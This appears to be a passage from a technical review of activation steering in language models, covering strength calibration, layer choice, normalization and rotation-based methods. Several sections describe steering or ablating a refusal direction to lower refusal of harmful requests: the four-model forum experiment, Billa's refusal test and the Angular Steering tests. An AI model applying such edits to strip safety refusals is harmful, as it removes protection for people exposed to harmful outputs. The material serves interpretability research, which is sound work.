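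Raw coefficients can also create false findings. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) steered Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters towards concepts such as Paris. With the usual recipe, the effect rose steadily with model size, which suggested that larger models were easier to steer. But the vector's length ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 of the activation's length across model sizes, with no clear order. When they expressed strength as a fraction of activation length and chose the layer and strength on held-out concepts, steering still worked at every size, but the trend was no longer significant (+0.31 per doubling of size, 95% confidence interval −0.11 to +0.73, so a moderate trend is still possible). The trend also depended on how they measured the effect. With a stricter measure, it wasn't significant even with raw coefficients.

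**Natural length.** Panickssery and colleagues added the difference of means at its original length, times a multiplier m. They compared layers at multipliers of −1 and 1, and kept the multipliers small in open-ended tests because larger ones made the text worse. This method is attractive because it ties m to the data. At m = 1, steering moves an activation by the distance between the average example of the behaviour and the average example of its opposite.

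*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which steers emotions in a model that handles both images and text, argues for this choice. At layers 22 to 24, the activations have average lengths of about 244 to 391, while the differences of means have lengths of 33 to 59. Natural length there is therefore a relative strength of about 0.14, and adding a vector as long as the activation would push it about seven times as far as any contrast in the data. Together with the figures of Wu and colleagues, this puts a steering vector's natural length at very roughly an eighth to a quarter of the activation's length.

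The weakness of natural length is that it also depends on how well the examples agree. Suppose each pair of examples gives a difference of length 40. If all the differences point the same way, their average also has length 40. In general, the average over many pairs has a length of about 40√c, where c is the average cosine between the differences, so it is about 28 for c = 0.5 and 13 for c = 0.1. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that individual differences are about equally long across datasets, but the steering vectors made from them vary widely in length because the differences partly cancel. A multiplier of 1 therefore steers some behaviours much more strongly than others.

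This is partly useful, because examples that disagree give a less reliable direction, and the short vector they produce limits how far steering moves activations along it. Scaling every vector to the same length removes that limit, so the original length is worth recording first.

**A fraction of the layer's mean length.** Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, made vectors for seven behaviours in four models and first rescaled them so that, at each layer, all seven had their average length, m_ℓ. With r_ℓ for the average length of unsteered activations at layer ℓ, the relative strength is

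η = |α| m_ℓ / r_ℓ

To apply the same strength at several layers, one turns the formula round:

α = η r_ℓ / m_ℓ

Raj did this with η = 0.20 at seven depths in each model to test how steering one behaviour affects the others. For a steering vector of length 1, m_ℓ is 1 and the formula becomes α = ηr_ℓ, as in the last column of the layer table.

This method needs only one measurement per layer, and the addition is still a constant vector. It also gives a number that researchers can compare across studies. Across 56 steered settings, Raj found a rank correlation of 0.82 between η and the loss in predicting ordinary text. So η tracks damage, as a measure of strength should, though this doesn't prove that it predicts damage better than α would have.

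The average activation length is a poor guide for setting the strength when lengths vary a lot between tokens. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) therefore multiplied the strength η by the length of each activation they steered. They tried values of η from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, using the same scale for Llama, Qwen and Gemma. If the steering vector is perpendicular to the activation, the activation turns by an angle θ that satisfies tan θ = η, so the angle is the same for every token. The only extra computation is one length per steered token.

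Even then, tokens end at different concept scores because they start at different ones. At η = 0.5, a token that starts at −0.2 ends at 0.29, one that starts at 0 ends at 0.45, and one that starts at 0.2 ends at 0.58. Methods that set the final angle directly remove this difference too.

Measuring strength relative to the activation's length makes results comparable, but one still has to search for the best value. Wu and colleagues also tried one fixed setting in all five Qwen3 sizes, adding a vector of the same length as the activation, two thirds of the way up the model. The share of concepts that passed their test varied between 0.25 and 0.88 with no pattern. When they used more concepts and chose the layer and strength on held-out data, the share was between 0.71 and 1.00. They found that the effect of steering rises with strength, peaks at a low to intermediate value and then falls,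 so a strength near the peak for one model can be well past it for another.

### How much lengths vary within a layer

Most of the variation comes from a few extreme tokens. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes how, in Llama and Qwen models, a few tokens have activations that can exceed the typical scale by several orders of magnitude. The extreme token is usually the first one. Gahtan and colleagues report that the length of its activation peaks at 310 times the normal level at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B, and at 11 times at layer 7 of Gemma 3 12B.

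Other tokens can have extreme activations too. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) traces the eight tokens of "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." through several models and finds large values mainly at "Summer" and the first full stop. These tokens are attention sinks, that is, other tokens attend to them heavily regardless of their content. The size of extreme activations also depends on the architecture. In Pythia 410M, the largest single coordinate is 17,536, at the first token, but in a version with an added gate on the attention output, no measured coordinate exceeds 378 (*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, 2026).

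One such token can ruin a calibration based on average length. Suppose the first token in a prompt has length 310 and every other token has length 1. In a 500-token prompt, the average is 1.6, so a coefficient based on it would be 60% too high for every token but the first. In a 20-token prompt, the average is 16, so the coefficient would be 16 times what it should be for those tokens. The median length is 1 in both cases.

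The first token also matters for the choice between the last two methods. A coefficient based on the layer's mean length hardly changes the direction of the first token's activation, which is hundreds of times longer than the rest. Per-token scaling turns it as far as all the others, which could disturb the whole text because so many tokens attend to it. This can be avoided by not steering the first token. Panickssery and colleagues did this by adding the vector only after the prompt.

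Without the extreme tokens, lengths are usually quite similar. Aparin and Gaintseva measured the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, three quarters of the way up seven models. These are four of them, averaged over ten collections of text:

| Model | Last prompt token | Generated tokens | All prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 8% | 13% | 140% |
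| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 7% | 11% | 479% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base model | 9% | 90% | 126% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 53% | 21% | 100% |

The values in the last column are large because they pool the extreme tokens with the ordinary ones. For generated tokens, which people steer most often, the variation is modest in the instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models. It is much larger in the base Llama model when it generates freely.

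Suppose someone sets α so that the average activation turns by 27 degrees (η = 0.5). If activation lengths vary by 8%, activations one standard deviation above and below the mean length turn by 25 and 29 degrees, respectively. If they vary by 53%, the angles are 18 and 47 degrees. Per-token scaling would therefore change almost nothing at 8% variation but a lot at 53%.

#### The disagreement about Gemma

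Aparin and Gaintseva found that lengths varied far more in Gemma than in the other models, and suggested that its architecture, with output normalization, is responsible. But Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, found that lengths in Gemma 2 2B varied by only 5% to 13% from the fourth layer on. That is slightly more than in most of the other models they tested, but far below Aparin and Gaintseva's 53%.

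The choice of text doesn't explain the gap. Dalili and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and Aparin and Gaintseva measured 51% for their Gemma model on the same dataset. Output normalization can't be the whole explanation either, because both Gemma models have it.

Three differences remain. One model has 9 billion parameters and the other 2 billion, the larger one is instruction-tuned, and Aparin and Gaintseva measured the last token of a prompt, whereas Dalili and colleagues measured the last token of a question followed by its answer. The choice of token could matter a lot. In the 9-billion-parameter model, the variation was 53% at the end of prompts but 21% on generated tokens, and it ranged from 17% to 88% across the ten collections of text. If most of the answers end in a full stop, Dalili and colleagues were largely comparing the same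 token with itself, which would make the lengths look more uniform. This is a guess, because neither team measured the other's model. For Llama and Qwen, both sets of measurements show little variation at the last token. For Gemma 2, one should measure the variation on the tokens one intends to steer.

### A test of calibration in four models

In June 2026 a forum user tested whether one rule could set the strength in four instruction-tuned models, from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The rule used a short calibration run to measure the mean activation length r_ℓ at each layer, and then set

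α_ℓ = k r_ℓ / √d

where d is the number of coordinates and k is a multiplier, normally 1. The experiment steered the models towards or away from refusing harmful requests, at layers between 40% and 90% of the way up, and another language model judged the answers.

Before steering, the safety scores were 99% for Gemma, 90% for Qwen, 89% for Llama and 63% for Mistral. Adding the vector raised all four scores, and subtracting it lowered them. At k = 1, Gemma reached 100% and Qwen 97%, but at k = 3 every model collapsed. Steering only the last token had a weaker effect than steering all tokens but stayed stable over a wider range of strengths.

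Making α proportional to r_ℓ is sound, because it gives the same relative strength at every layer, whatever the constant. The √d comes from the dot product of a random unit vector with an activation h, which typically has size ‖h‖/√d. At k = 1, steering therefore adds about as much of the vector as an activation would contain by chance. That is a convenient unit, but steering vectors aren't random, and the argument doesn't imply that this amount should change behaviour without breaking the model.

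The amount added at each layer is tiny. For d = 4,096, η is 1/64, or 1.6%, which turns an activation by less than one degree. The effect is still plausible because the additions accumulate across layers. In a 32-layer model, the range from 40% to 90% covers about 16 layers. If the stream didn't grow and the vectors at all 16 layers pointed the same way, the additions would sum to 25% of the activation's length at k = 1 and 75% at k = 3. If the vectors were perpendicular to one another, the sums would be 6% and 19%. The true sums are probably in between, so both settings fall within the range that people use when they steer a single layer. When several layers are steered, η is comparable with a single-layer result only after the contributions are added up.

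The experiment is evidence that a rule based on activation length can find a usable strength in four families without separate tuning. It is weaker evidence that they all collapse at the same relative strength, because a model that fails just above k = 1 and one that fails just below k = 3 have both collapsed by k = 3. The experiment also did not compare the rule with an uncalibrated coefficient, and Gemma's score had almost no room to improve. The models were too similar in size to show whether √d belongs in the formula. Common values of d, such as 3,584 and 4,096, have square roots of about 60 and 64, so a plain constant would have done about as well.

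### A first sweep

The following procedure combines the methods that held up best. The cut-offs in it are rules of thumb.

1. Load the model exactly as it will run, with the same numerical precision and chat format. Run about a hundred typical prompts without steering, and let the model answer them.
2. At each candidate layer, record the activation lengths of the tokens to be steered. Leave out the first token. Note the median length r and the coefficient of variation.
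3. Make the steering vector, and note its natural length divided by r. Then scale it to length 1.
4. If the coefficient of variation is below about 15%, add ηr v̂ to each activation. If it is higher, use η‖h‖v̂.
5. Try η = 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, with both signs. For a perpendicular vector these correspond to turns of 3, 6, 11, 17, 27 and 35 degrees. The steps are closer together at the low end because natural lengths often fall between 0.1 and 0.3, and steps of 0.1 from zero could miss a peak there.
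6. At each strength, also add a random vector of the same length. In Raj's experiments, random vectors had almost no effect on the target behaviour, while the real ones raised its score by 0.12 on average. If the random vector has a similar effect to the real one, the size of the push is responsible and not its direction.
7. Check fluency and capability along with the behaviour, since they limit how far η can go. Choose the strength on one set of prompts and report the result on another.
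8. Report η, r and α together, along with the layer and the token positions.

It is better to compare layers with η fixed and let α change. Panickssery et al. and Raj both began by scanning every layer at coefficients of −1 and 1. The vector's length relative to the stream can differ between layers, so such a scan may favour a layer partly because the steering was stronger there.

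## Choosing the layer and the place within it

Once steering strength is on a common scale, layers can be compared fairly. At a good layer for steering, the concept is separable, meaning that activations with the concept differ from those without it in a consistent direction. Enough sublayers must also follow to turn the edit into different behaviour, and the next normalization layer must not spoil the edit. Concepts are often not separable in the earliest layers, and the last layers have few sublayers after them, so many people steer in the middle layers. This works for some concepts but fails completely for others.

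### What a layer sweep finds

A direct way to choose a layer is a sweep, which means steering at each layer in turn and comparing the results. With ordinary steering vectors, a poor result could be due to either the layer or the vector. In the 2026 revision of *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii and colleagues avoided this problem by training the vectors. They added a vector to the output of one layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and trained only that vector, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to math problems. They repeated this for each of the 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. The results are estimates of the most that a single added vector can achieve at each layer.

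| Position of the vector | Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No vector | 14.3% |
| One of layers 0 to 22 | 35.1% to 40.1% |
| Layer 23 | 20.9% |
| Layer 24 | 21.1% |
| Layer 25 | 38.2% |
| Layer 26 | 36.9% |
| Layer 27, the last | 29.4% |
| Every layer, with its own vector | 42.9% |
| No vector, but all weights fine-tuned | 43.8% |

Apart from layers 23, 24 and 27, the choice of layer makes little difference. Results for Llama 3.1 8B were similar, with accuracy between 20% and 25% at every layer except the last, where it was 14.7%. Large differences between middle layers in an ordinary sweep may therefore come from the quality of the vectors. However, this is only one task, and training can adapt the vector at each layer to whatever strategy works there.

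A vector added at the last layer can only make some tokens more likely and others less, because no sublayer follows. Sinii and colleagues multiplied the last-layer vector by the unembedding matrix and found that it favoured the token "To" most. Its effect was concentrated on the first word of the answer. When they put "To" at the end of each prompt and left the model unsteered, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama the equivalent word was "Step", and adding it to the prompt beat the vector under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. This was probably because the vector kept affecting later tokens too.

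The vector at layer 26 scored 7.5 points higher than the one at layer 27, the last layer. To find out why, the researchers let the layer-26 vector bypass parts of the last layer. When it bypassed the whole layer, it did about as well as the layer-27 vector. When it bypassed only attention, it kept more than half of its gain, so the MLP was the main contributor. A vector trained directly between the last attention sublayer and the last MLP reached 38.8%.

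### The dip at layers 23 and 24

The low scores at layers 23 and 24 are the clearest sign that a normalization layer can make an edit less effective. Sinii and colleagues trained more vectors at each point between the MLP of layer 24 and the MLP of layer 25. Accuracy largely recovered when they added the vector just after layer 25's input normalization. They concluded that passing through this normalization limits the vector's effect.

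How it does so is less clear. In a pre-norm model, the residual stream also carries the vector around the normalization layer to everything that follows, so layer 25's input normalization can only have changed the copy that attention receives. Perhaps its gain enlarges parts of the vector that disturb attention, which limited training to a weaker vector. Edits made at layers 0 to 22 also pass through layer 25 but work well, so the layers in between may change them into a form that disturbs attention less.

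The dip was smaller with greedy decoding. Layers 23 and 24 reached 31% and 33%, compared with 25% for the unsteered model and 41% for layer 25, so their gap to layer 25 roughly halved. Llama had no such dip. Since nothing in the architecture predicts where a dip will occur, the neighbours of any layer that performs badly are worth testing.

### Cheaper predictors

A full sweep of a 32-layer model takes 32 steered runs for each strength, so a cheap way to shortlist layers would help. One test uses only the mean activations μ₊ and μ₋ from which people make the steering vector. It keeps the layers where the two means lie on opposite sides of zero along the steering direction:

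v̂·μ₊ > 0  and  v̂·μ₋ < 0

Selective Steering, a method that rotates activations, chooses its layers this way. The test is less informative if v is the layer's own difference of means, because then

v·μ₊ = ‖μ₊‖² − μ₊·μ₋  and  v·μ₋ = μ₊·μ₋ − ‖μ₋‖²

If the two means are equally long, the signs are opposite however small the angle between them. If the angle is 10 degrees and the lengths are 100 and 98, both products are positive and the layer fails the test. The test can therefore reject a layer because of a 2% difference in length, which the next normalization layer would remove. Using one fixed direction for all layers makes the test stricter, since a direction from layer 15 may not separate anything at layer 5. Neither version accounts for how widely individual activations scatter around their means.

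#### Linear accessibility

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) proposes linear accessibility as a predictor. It is based on the logit lens, which applies the final normalization and the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as if the model ended there. A concept's linear accessibility at a layer is the share of prompts for which the logit lens gives the correct next token. Computing it for every layer takes one run per prompt and no training.

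Billa tested the predictor on five tasks in Gemma 2 2B, whose 26 layers are numbered 0 to 25. One task was to continue sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday". For each task, the steering vector was the mean activation on prompts with one particular answer, such as "November", minus the mean on the other prompts. Billa measured success by how much steering raised that answer's probability on the other prompts.

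Linear accessibility was zero from layer 0 to layer 15 in all five tasks and rose steeply between layers 18 and 24. Across layers, its rank correlation with the effect of steering was between 0.72 and 0.87. Both quantities increase with depth, which exaggerates the relationship, but a correlation of 0.51 remained after Billa controlled for depth. The table gives the rise in probability at the layers that different rules choose:

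| Task | Best layer of all | Highest linear accessibility | Always layer 24 | Best trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
| Word forms and opposites | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.243 | not tested |
| Analogies | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 | not tested |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

The second column excludes the last layer. Without that exclusion, the rule picks the last layer for geography, where steering had almost no effect.

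The probes in the last column had accuracies above 93% at every layer, including those where steering had no effect. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a linear classifier can find a direction that separates two groups at almost any layer, but steering along that direction works only if it affects the rest of the model's computation.

Choosing the layer by linear accessibility works clearly better than the usual practice of steering at a middle layer. Steering at layer 13 had no measurable effect in four tasks and raised the probability by only 0.006 in the fifth. However, always steering at layer 24 worked nearly as well as choosing by linear accessibility, so most of the benefit came from using a late layer.

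Linear accessibility can also indicate which concepts one can steer at all. In five models, peak accessibility had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect over about two dozen pairs of answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia". This correlation is partly trivial because many concepts had near-zero accessibility and no steering effect. Among concepts with accessibility above 0.1, the correlation was still 0.84 in Llama 3.1 8B but only 0.52 in Gemma 2 2B.

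#### Perturbation sensitivity

Billa's other measure is perturbation sensitivity, the average change in the logits per unit length of a small random vector:

λ = average of ‖f(h + aε) − f(h)‖ / a

Here ε is a random vector of length 1, a is 1% of the activation's length, and f is the rest of the model from that layer to the logits. Layers with a high λ responded poorly to steering, with rank correlations between −0.73 and −0.99 in the five tasks. Billa attributes this to unstable representations, which a high λ indicates and which make the effects of steering unpredictable.

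Normalization could explain part of this. A vector of length 1 turns a short activation further than a long one. Activations get longer with depth, so λ would fall even if the model responded equally at every layer to a turn of a given angle. On the arithmetic prompts, λ fell from 1,038 at layer 18 to 415 at layer 24, a factor of 2.5. Activations in this model grow by an average of 8% a layer, which by itself would reduce λ by a factor of 1.6 over those six layers. Multiplying λ by the activation's length removes this effect and would give a fairer comparison of layers.

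#### Words and behaviours

All of these tasks have single-token answers, which favours late layers. Near the end of the model, a steering vector works mainly through its product with the unembedding matrix, so it has to point towards the desired word. A behaviour such as refusal or sycophancy isn't a single word, and the model needs some layers after the steering to turn it into words. Panickssery and colleagues, for example, steered sycophancy at layer 13 of 32.

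This fits Billa's own test of refusal in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, which has 16 layers. The refusal direction separated harmful from harmless prompts with 98.8% accuracy at the middle layer, and steering worked from that layer onwards. Subtracting the refusal vector at layer 0 left the answers unchanged. By contrast, turning "London" into "Paris" worked at layer 13 of a 16-layer OLMo 2 model but had no effect at layer 8.

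True and false sentences are also easiest to separate around the middle of the model. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) measured how well a single direction separates them in 14 small models, and the best layer was between 36% and 63% of the way up. In all 14 models, attention's output at that layer separated the sentences better than the residual stream did. Attention's output may therefore be a good place to find a steering vector, but this result doesn't show that adding one there works better. A sensible shortlist is the last quarter of the layers for a specific word and the middle third for a behaviour. A small sweep can then compare the layers on the shortlist.

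### What later layers do to an edit

Later layers change their outputs in response to an injected vector. If they didn't, the vector would stay the same and only be diluted as the residual stream grew. Sinii and colleagues ran the model with and without steering and subtracted one stream from the other at every later layer. One layer after the injection point, the shift was still nearly the same for all tokens, with an average cosine of at least 0.8 to the mean shift. It then varied more from token to token. For a vector added at layer 0, the cosine fell to 0.31 by layer 25, then rose to 0.57 at the last layer.

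An edit's effect at the end of the model depended little on the layer where it was injected. The mean shifts there from any two injection layers had a cosine of at least 0.75, unless one of them was the last layer. But when an edit reached a later layer, the change it produced was often nearly perpendicular to the vector that training had found for that layer. The layers seem to convert different edits into a similar change in the output in different ways.

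Some sublayers counteract a direction. Vicidomini found that after the layer where truth was easiest to read, attention tended to strengthen the truth direction, while the MLPs' output tended to oppose it. In TinyLlama, the probability of ranking a true sentence above a false one fell from 0.75 to 0.57 over three layers. When Vicidomini switched off the MLPs in those layers, it rose to 0.79 instead. But in a test on six models, removing only the part of an MLP's output along the truth direction recovered just 0.014 on average, so most of the loss has some other cause, such as the MLPs moving the information to new directions. These experiments followed the model's own truth signal, and an injected vector might be affected differently.

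### Steering several layers at once

Vectors added at several layers accumulate in the residual stream, most strongly when they point the same way. Vectors from neighbouring layers usually do, because the stream carries content forward. The difference of means at layer 10 contains the difference at layer 9, plus whatever layer 10 contributed. Adding both vectors therefore counts the older part twice, and steering at twelve layers counts the oldest part twelve times. One can avoid this by computing each vector with the earlier edits active and adding only the difference that remains.

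Deng (2026), in *GEMS*, measured how edits accumulate in Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 32 layers. Deng added three vectors, for empathy, accountability and minimalism, to attention's output in each of layers 9 to 20, and recorded the length of the stream on one prompt:

| Layer | Unsteered length | Steered length | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 9.3 | 10.2 | 1.09 |
| 14 | 10.5 | 24.6 | 2.34 |
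| 18 | 13.4 | 45.5 | 3.40 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 67.9 | 3.39 |
| 26 | 45.4 | 75.6 | 1.66 |
| 30 | 61.3 | 97.4 | 1.59 |
| 31 | 84.7 | 91.9 | 1.09 |

The edits accumulated as if they all pointed the same way. Assuming the extra content is perpendicular to the original, its length was 4.1 after one steered layer and 36 after nine. That is close to the 37 that nine aligned vectors of length 4.1 would give, and well above the 12 that nine mutually perpendicular ones would give. After twelve layers the length was 65, more than the 49 expected from aligned vectors, so the model's own sublayers had probably started to add to the extra content.

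The fall in the ratio after layer 20 is mostly dilution rather than recovery. The steered stream kept getting longer until layer 30, but the unsteered stream grew by a larger proportion because it started out much shorter. If later layers had added equally large perpendicular outputs in both runs, the steered lengths would have been within 5% of the measured ones up to layer 29. Only the last layer shortened the steered stream, from 97 to 92, so it may have removed some of the excess.

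The output did not recover either. The probability of the most likely next token fell from 43% to 11%. On ordinary text, steering at this strength raised perplexity from 15 to more than 120,000. Steering at a tenth of this strength raised it to 22, and steering at a fifth raised it to 100. So a normal activation length at the end of the model is no evidence that the model still works.

Deng also tested a version of the edit that keeps the edited vector's length fixed. The instruction-tuned model solved 49 of 50 school mathematics problems when this edit changed only attention's output, compared with 46 without steering. It solved 2 when the same kind of edit changed the residual stream, the whole layer's output. Deng attributes this drop to the edit damaging factual knowledge from the MLPs.

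The size of the edit may be a simpler reason. At its strongest, this method scales the steering vectors to about 15% of the length of the activations it edits. If attention's output is a fifth as long as the residual stream, 15% of it is 3% of the stream. Editing the stream directly would then be five times as strong at each of the twelve layers. A fair comparison would need to match the size of the edit that reaches the stream.

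### Self-repair

Later layers often undo some of the damage when a part of the model stops working, which researchers call self-repair. Normalization contributes to this even if no other head or neuron changes its behaviour. Suppose the final activation has length 100, and one attention head supplies a part of length 30, perpendicular to the rest. Removing that head reduces the length to about 95, so the final normalization enlarges everything else by about 5%. If the head supplied 1 point of a 5-point gap between two logits, the gap falls to 4.2 instead of 4, so normalization repairs about a fifth of the loss.

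*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this rescaling matters in GPT-2 small. The model completed sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, where the correct completion is "Mary". Three attention heads contribute much of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John". Removing them lowers the gap between the two names' logits only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads increase their direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68.

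To find such backups, they measured how much more removing each remaining head matters once the three main heads are gone. This score ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time. They then repeated the measurement with the normalization statistics frozen, so each normalization layer divided by the same number as in the intact model.

After freezing, the backups kept about 80% of their increase in importance, while the average change for the other heads fell below zero. Rescaling therefore did not cause most of the backups' increase. The score now ranked backups correctly 98% of the time. In this circuit, normalization gave many heads a modest boost, but specific heads did most of the repair.

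Gong and colleagues removed heads rather than steering, so their result applies only indirectly to steering. The closest steering case is subtracting a vector to suppress a behaviour. Heads after the injection point may then restore part of what the subtraction removed, so some of an apparent failure to steer could be self-repair. Freezing the normalization statistics would also be a useful check in steering experiments, because it separates the vector's direct effect from the effect of the changed divisor on everything else.

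### Before or after a normalization layer

A vector added to the residual stream reaches every later sublayer, whereas one added just after an input normalization enters only the next sublayer and affects the stream only through that sublayer's output. It also needs a different coefficient, because the normalization doesn't divide it by the activation's length or multiply it by the gain. By Gupta and colleagues' measurements, a vector of length 10 in Pythia 6.9B has a relative strength of 5% before the first normalization layer in a block and 13% after it. In Llama 3 8B, a vector of the same length has a relative strength of 83% before and 34% after.

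Output normalization adds another place to go wrong. Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 normalize both the input and the output of each sublayer. For attention, this gives

u = h + N_out( Attn( N_in(h) ) )

and the MLP has the same arrangement. Suppose someone's code adds a vector s to the output of the attention module. In Llama or Qwen, s goes straight into the stream at full length. In Gemma, the stream receives N_out(Attn(…) + s), so the model rescales s together with attention's own output.

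Take an s of length 20, perpendicular to attention's output, and an output normalization that sets every vector to length 40:

| Length of attention's raw output | Amount of s that reaches the stream | Amount of attention's own output that reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38.8 | 9.7 |
| 20 | 28.3 | 28.3 |
| 200 | 4.0 | 39.8 |

Without steering, the last column would be 40 in every row. The same code adds between a fifth and almost twice the intended amount of s, and in the first row it also removes three quarters of what attention would have written. A larger coefficient can't raise the amount of s above 40. The output normalization's gain also changes the direction of s by stretching some coordinates more than others. Adding s after the output normalization avoids these problems.

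OLMo 2 normalizes each sublayer's output but not its input, so its sublayers read the raw residual stream. An added vector therefore doesn't shrink the original content entering the next MLP, whereas in Llama it does. The vector reduces that content's share later, when normalization fixes the length of the MLP's output.

Vicidomini tested the effect of reading from the wrong place in Gemma 2 by recording what attention and the MLP contribute in each layer and comparing the sum with the actual change in the residual stream. The recordings use hooks, pieces of code that read or change a model's activations while it runs. Hooks on the attention and MLP modules themselves pass this check in Llama and Qwen. In Gemma 2 they gave a median relative error of 0.94, where recording no contribution at all would give 1. After Vicidomini moved the hooks to the outputs of the two output normalizations,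 the error fell to 0.00000008. These figures don't measure the effect on steering, but a vector added through the misplaced hooks would be rescaled by the output normalizations.

Component names in the code make it easy to choose the wrong injection point. In Llama and Qwen, `post_attention_layernorm` normalizes the MLP's input, but in Gemma 2 it normalizes attention's output. Code that finds its injection point by this name will run without an error in both designs but modify a different activation in each.

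The safest place for a hook is the residual stream between two layers, because a vector added there enters at full length in all of these models. Anyone who needs to place a hook inside a layer can run the same check first. The check requires 32-bit precision, because at lower precision the rounding errors in large activations can hide the small changes between layers.

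## Deciding whether to add, rotate or rescale

Adding a steering vector turns an activation and usually lengthens it. Rotation turns the activation and keeps its length, while rescaling changes only the length. Someone who has decided how far to turn an activation still has to choose its length. Some researchers consider preserving the length essential, while others find that strong steering does less damage when activations get longer.

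### The argument for rotation

The amount by which addition lengthens an activation depends on the relative strength η and on the concept score γ₀ before steering:

‖h + αv̂‖ / ‖h‖ = √(1 + 2ηγ₀ + η²)

At η = 0.5, addition makes an activation 12% longer if its score starts at 0, 20% longer at 0.2, and 2% longer at −0.2. *Spherical Steering* (You, Deng and Chen, 2026) argues that this change is uncontrolled and works against normalization layers, which stabilize length and leave direction to carry the meaning. Vu and Nguyen argue for rotation because RMSNorm keeps only an activation's direction before it applies the gain. An angle is also easier to set than a coefficient, because it doesn't depend on how long activations are at a given layer.

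Vu and Nguyen also write that older methods already act as rotations on the next sublayer's input. Adding a vector before a normalization layer has the same immediate effect as rotating the activation by less than 180 degrees. Directional ablation, which removes an activation's component along v̂, has the same effect as rotating the activation to exactly 90 degrees from v̂.

Because normalization discards an activation's length, there is good reason to describe steering by its angle. There is little reason to keep the length fixed, since preserving it can only matter if the edit comes after the normalization layer or if length has some effect further along the residual stream.

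### Rotating within a fixed plane

Vu and Nguyen's Angular Steering rotates activations within the same plane at every layer. To find this plane, they compute a difference of means just after each normalization layer that precedes attention or an MLP. The first axis, b₁, is the difference that is most similar on average to all the others. The second axis, b₂, is the main direction in which these differences vary, with its component along b₁ removed.

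Let p be the part of the activation that lies in the plane. Angular Steering turns p to a chosen angle θ from b₁ and leaves the rest of the activation alone:

h′ = h − p + ‖p‖ (cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂)

Rotation usually turns the whole activation h much less than it turns p, the component of h in the rotation plane. If h has length 100 and p has length 20, reversing p turns h by 23 degrees. The concept score along b₁ can't rise above 0.2 in this example because rotation only redirects what is already in the plane, whereas addition doesn't have this limit.

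Vu and Nguyen apply this edit after every input normalization, not in the residual stream. Their adaptive version skips activations whose component along b₁ is negative.

The refusal tests covered six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, rotating activations in steps of 10 degrees around the full circle. The adaptive version mostly preserved accuracy on a set of short benchmarks, although Qwen 2.5 3B lost accuracy over about a third of the circle. Without the adaptive rule, the larger models stayed coherent at every angle, but the two 3B models often produced incoherent text. The choice of plane matters, because rotating in a random plane had little or no effect on refusal in five of the six models.

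### Rotating towards the steering vector

Spherical Steering, the method of You and colleagues, turns the whole activation towards v̂. If φ is the angle between the activation and v̂, and t is the fraction of that angle to cover, then

h′ = ‖h‖ · [ sin((1 − t)φ) ĥ + sin(tφ) v̂ ] / sin φ

At t = 0 the activation is unchanged, and at t = 1 it points along v̂. An activation that starts at a right angle to v̂ turns 18 degrees at t = 0.2, which gives it a concept score of 0.31.

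A gate sets t separately for each token. It computes δ = −tanh(κγ₀), which runs from −1 for activations that clearly express the concept to 1 for those that clearly express its opposite. The gate sets t to zero when δ is below a threshold δ₀. Above that threshold, t rises in proportion to δ − δ₀, up to a maximum t_max.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses this method with κ = 20 and δ₀ = −0.15. With these values, the gate does not rotate any activation with a concept score above about 0.008. An activation with a score of 0 gets 13% of the maximum rotation and one with a score of −0.05 gets 79%, so the gate works almost like an on/off switch for steering each token.

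You et al. compared Spherical Steering, which rotates activations, with additive methods on TruthfulQA. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Spherical Steering raised the average multiple-choice score from 38% to 53%, while contrastive activation addition reached 41%. They scored free-form answers by multiplying the share that were truthful by the share that were informative. Spherical Steering raised this score from 48% to 55%, and addition raised it to 50%. Spherical Steering's gain came from more informative answers, since truthfulness stayed at 82%. In Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, the free-form score rose from 74% to 78% with Spherical Steering but fell to 68% with addition.

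However, contrastive activation addition has no gate, so it steers every token, including those that need no steering. This comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of rotation from the benefit of the gate. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* has the same problem and warns that some of its rotation results mix the two effects.

Dalili and colleagues compared the two methods on four models, and neither was better overall. The first pair of columns shows the combined score on TruthfulQA, and the other two pairs come from a test of reducing toxicity:

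| Model | Truthful × informative: addition | Rotation | Toxicity: addition | Rotation | Perplexity: addition | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 37.9% | 37.7% | 0.076 | 0.147 | 75.6 | 21.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.2% | 60.8% | 0.167 | 0.099 | 18.9 | 21.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 63.5% | 0.152 | 0.123 | 19.6 | 23.0 |
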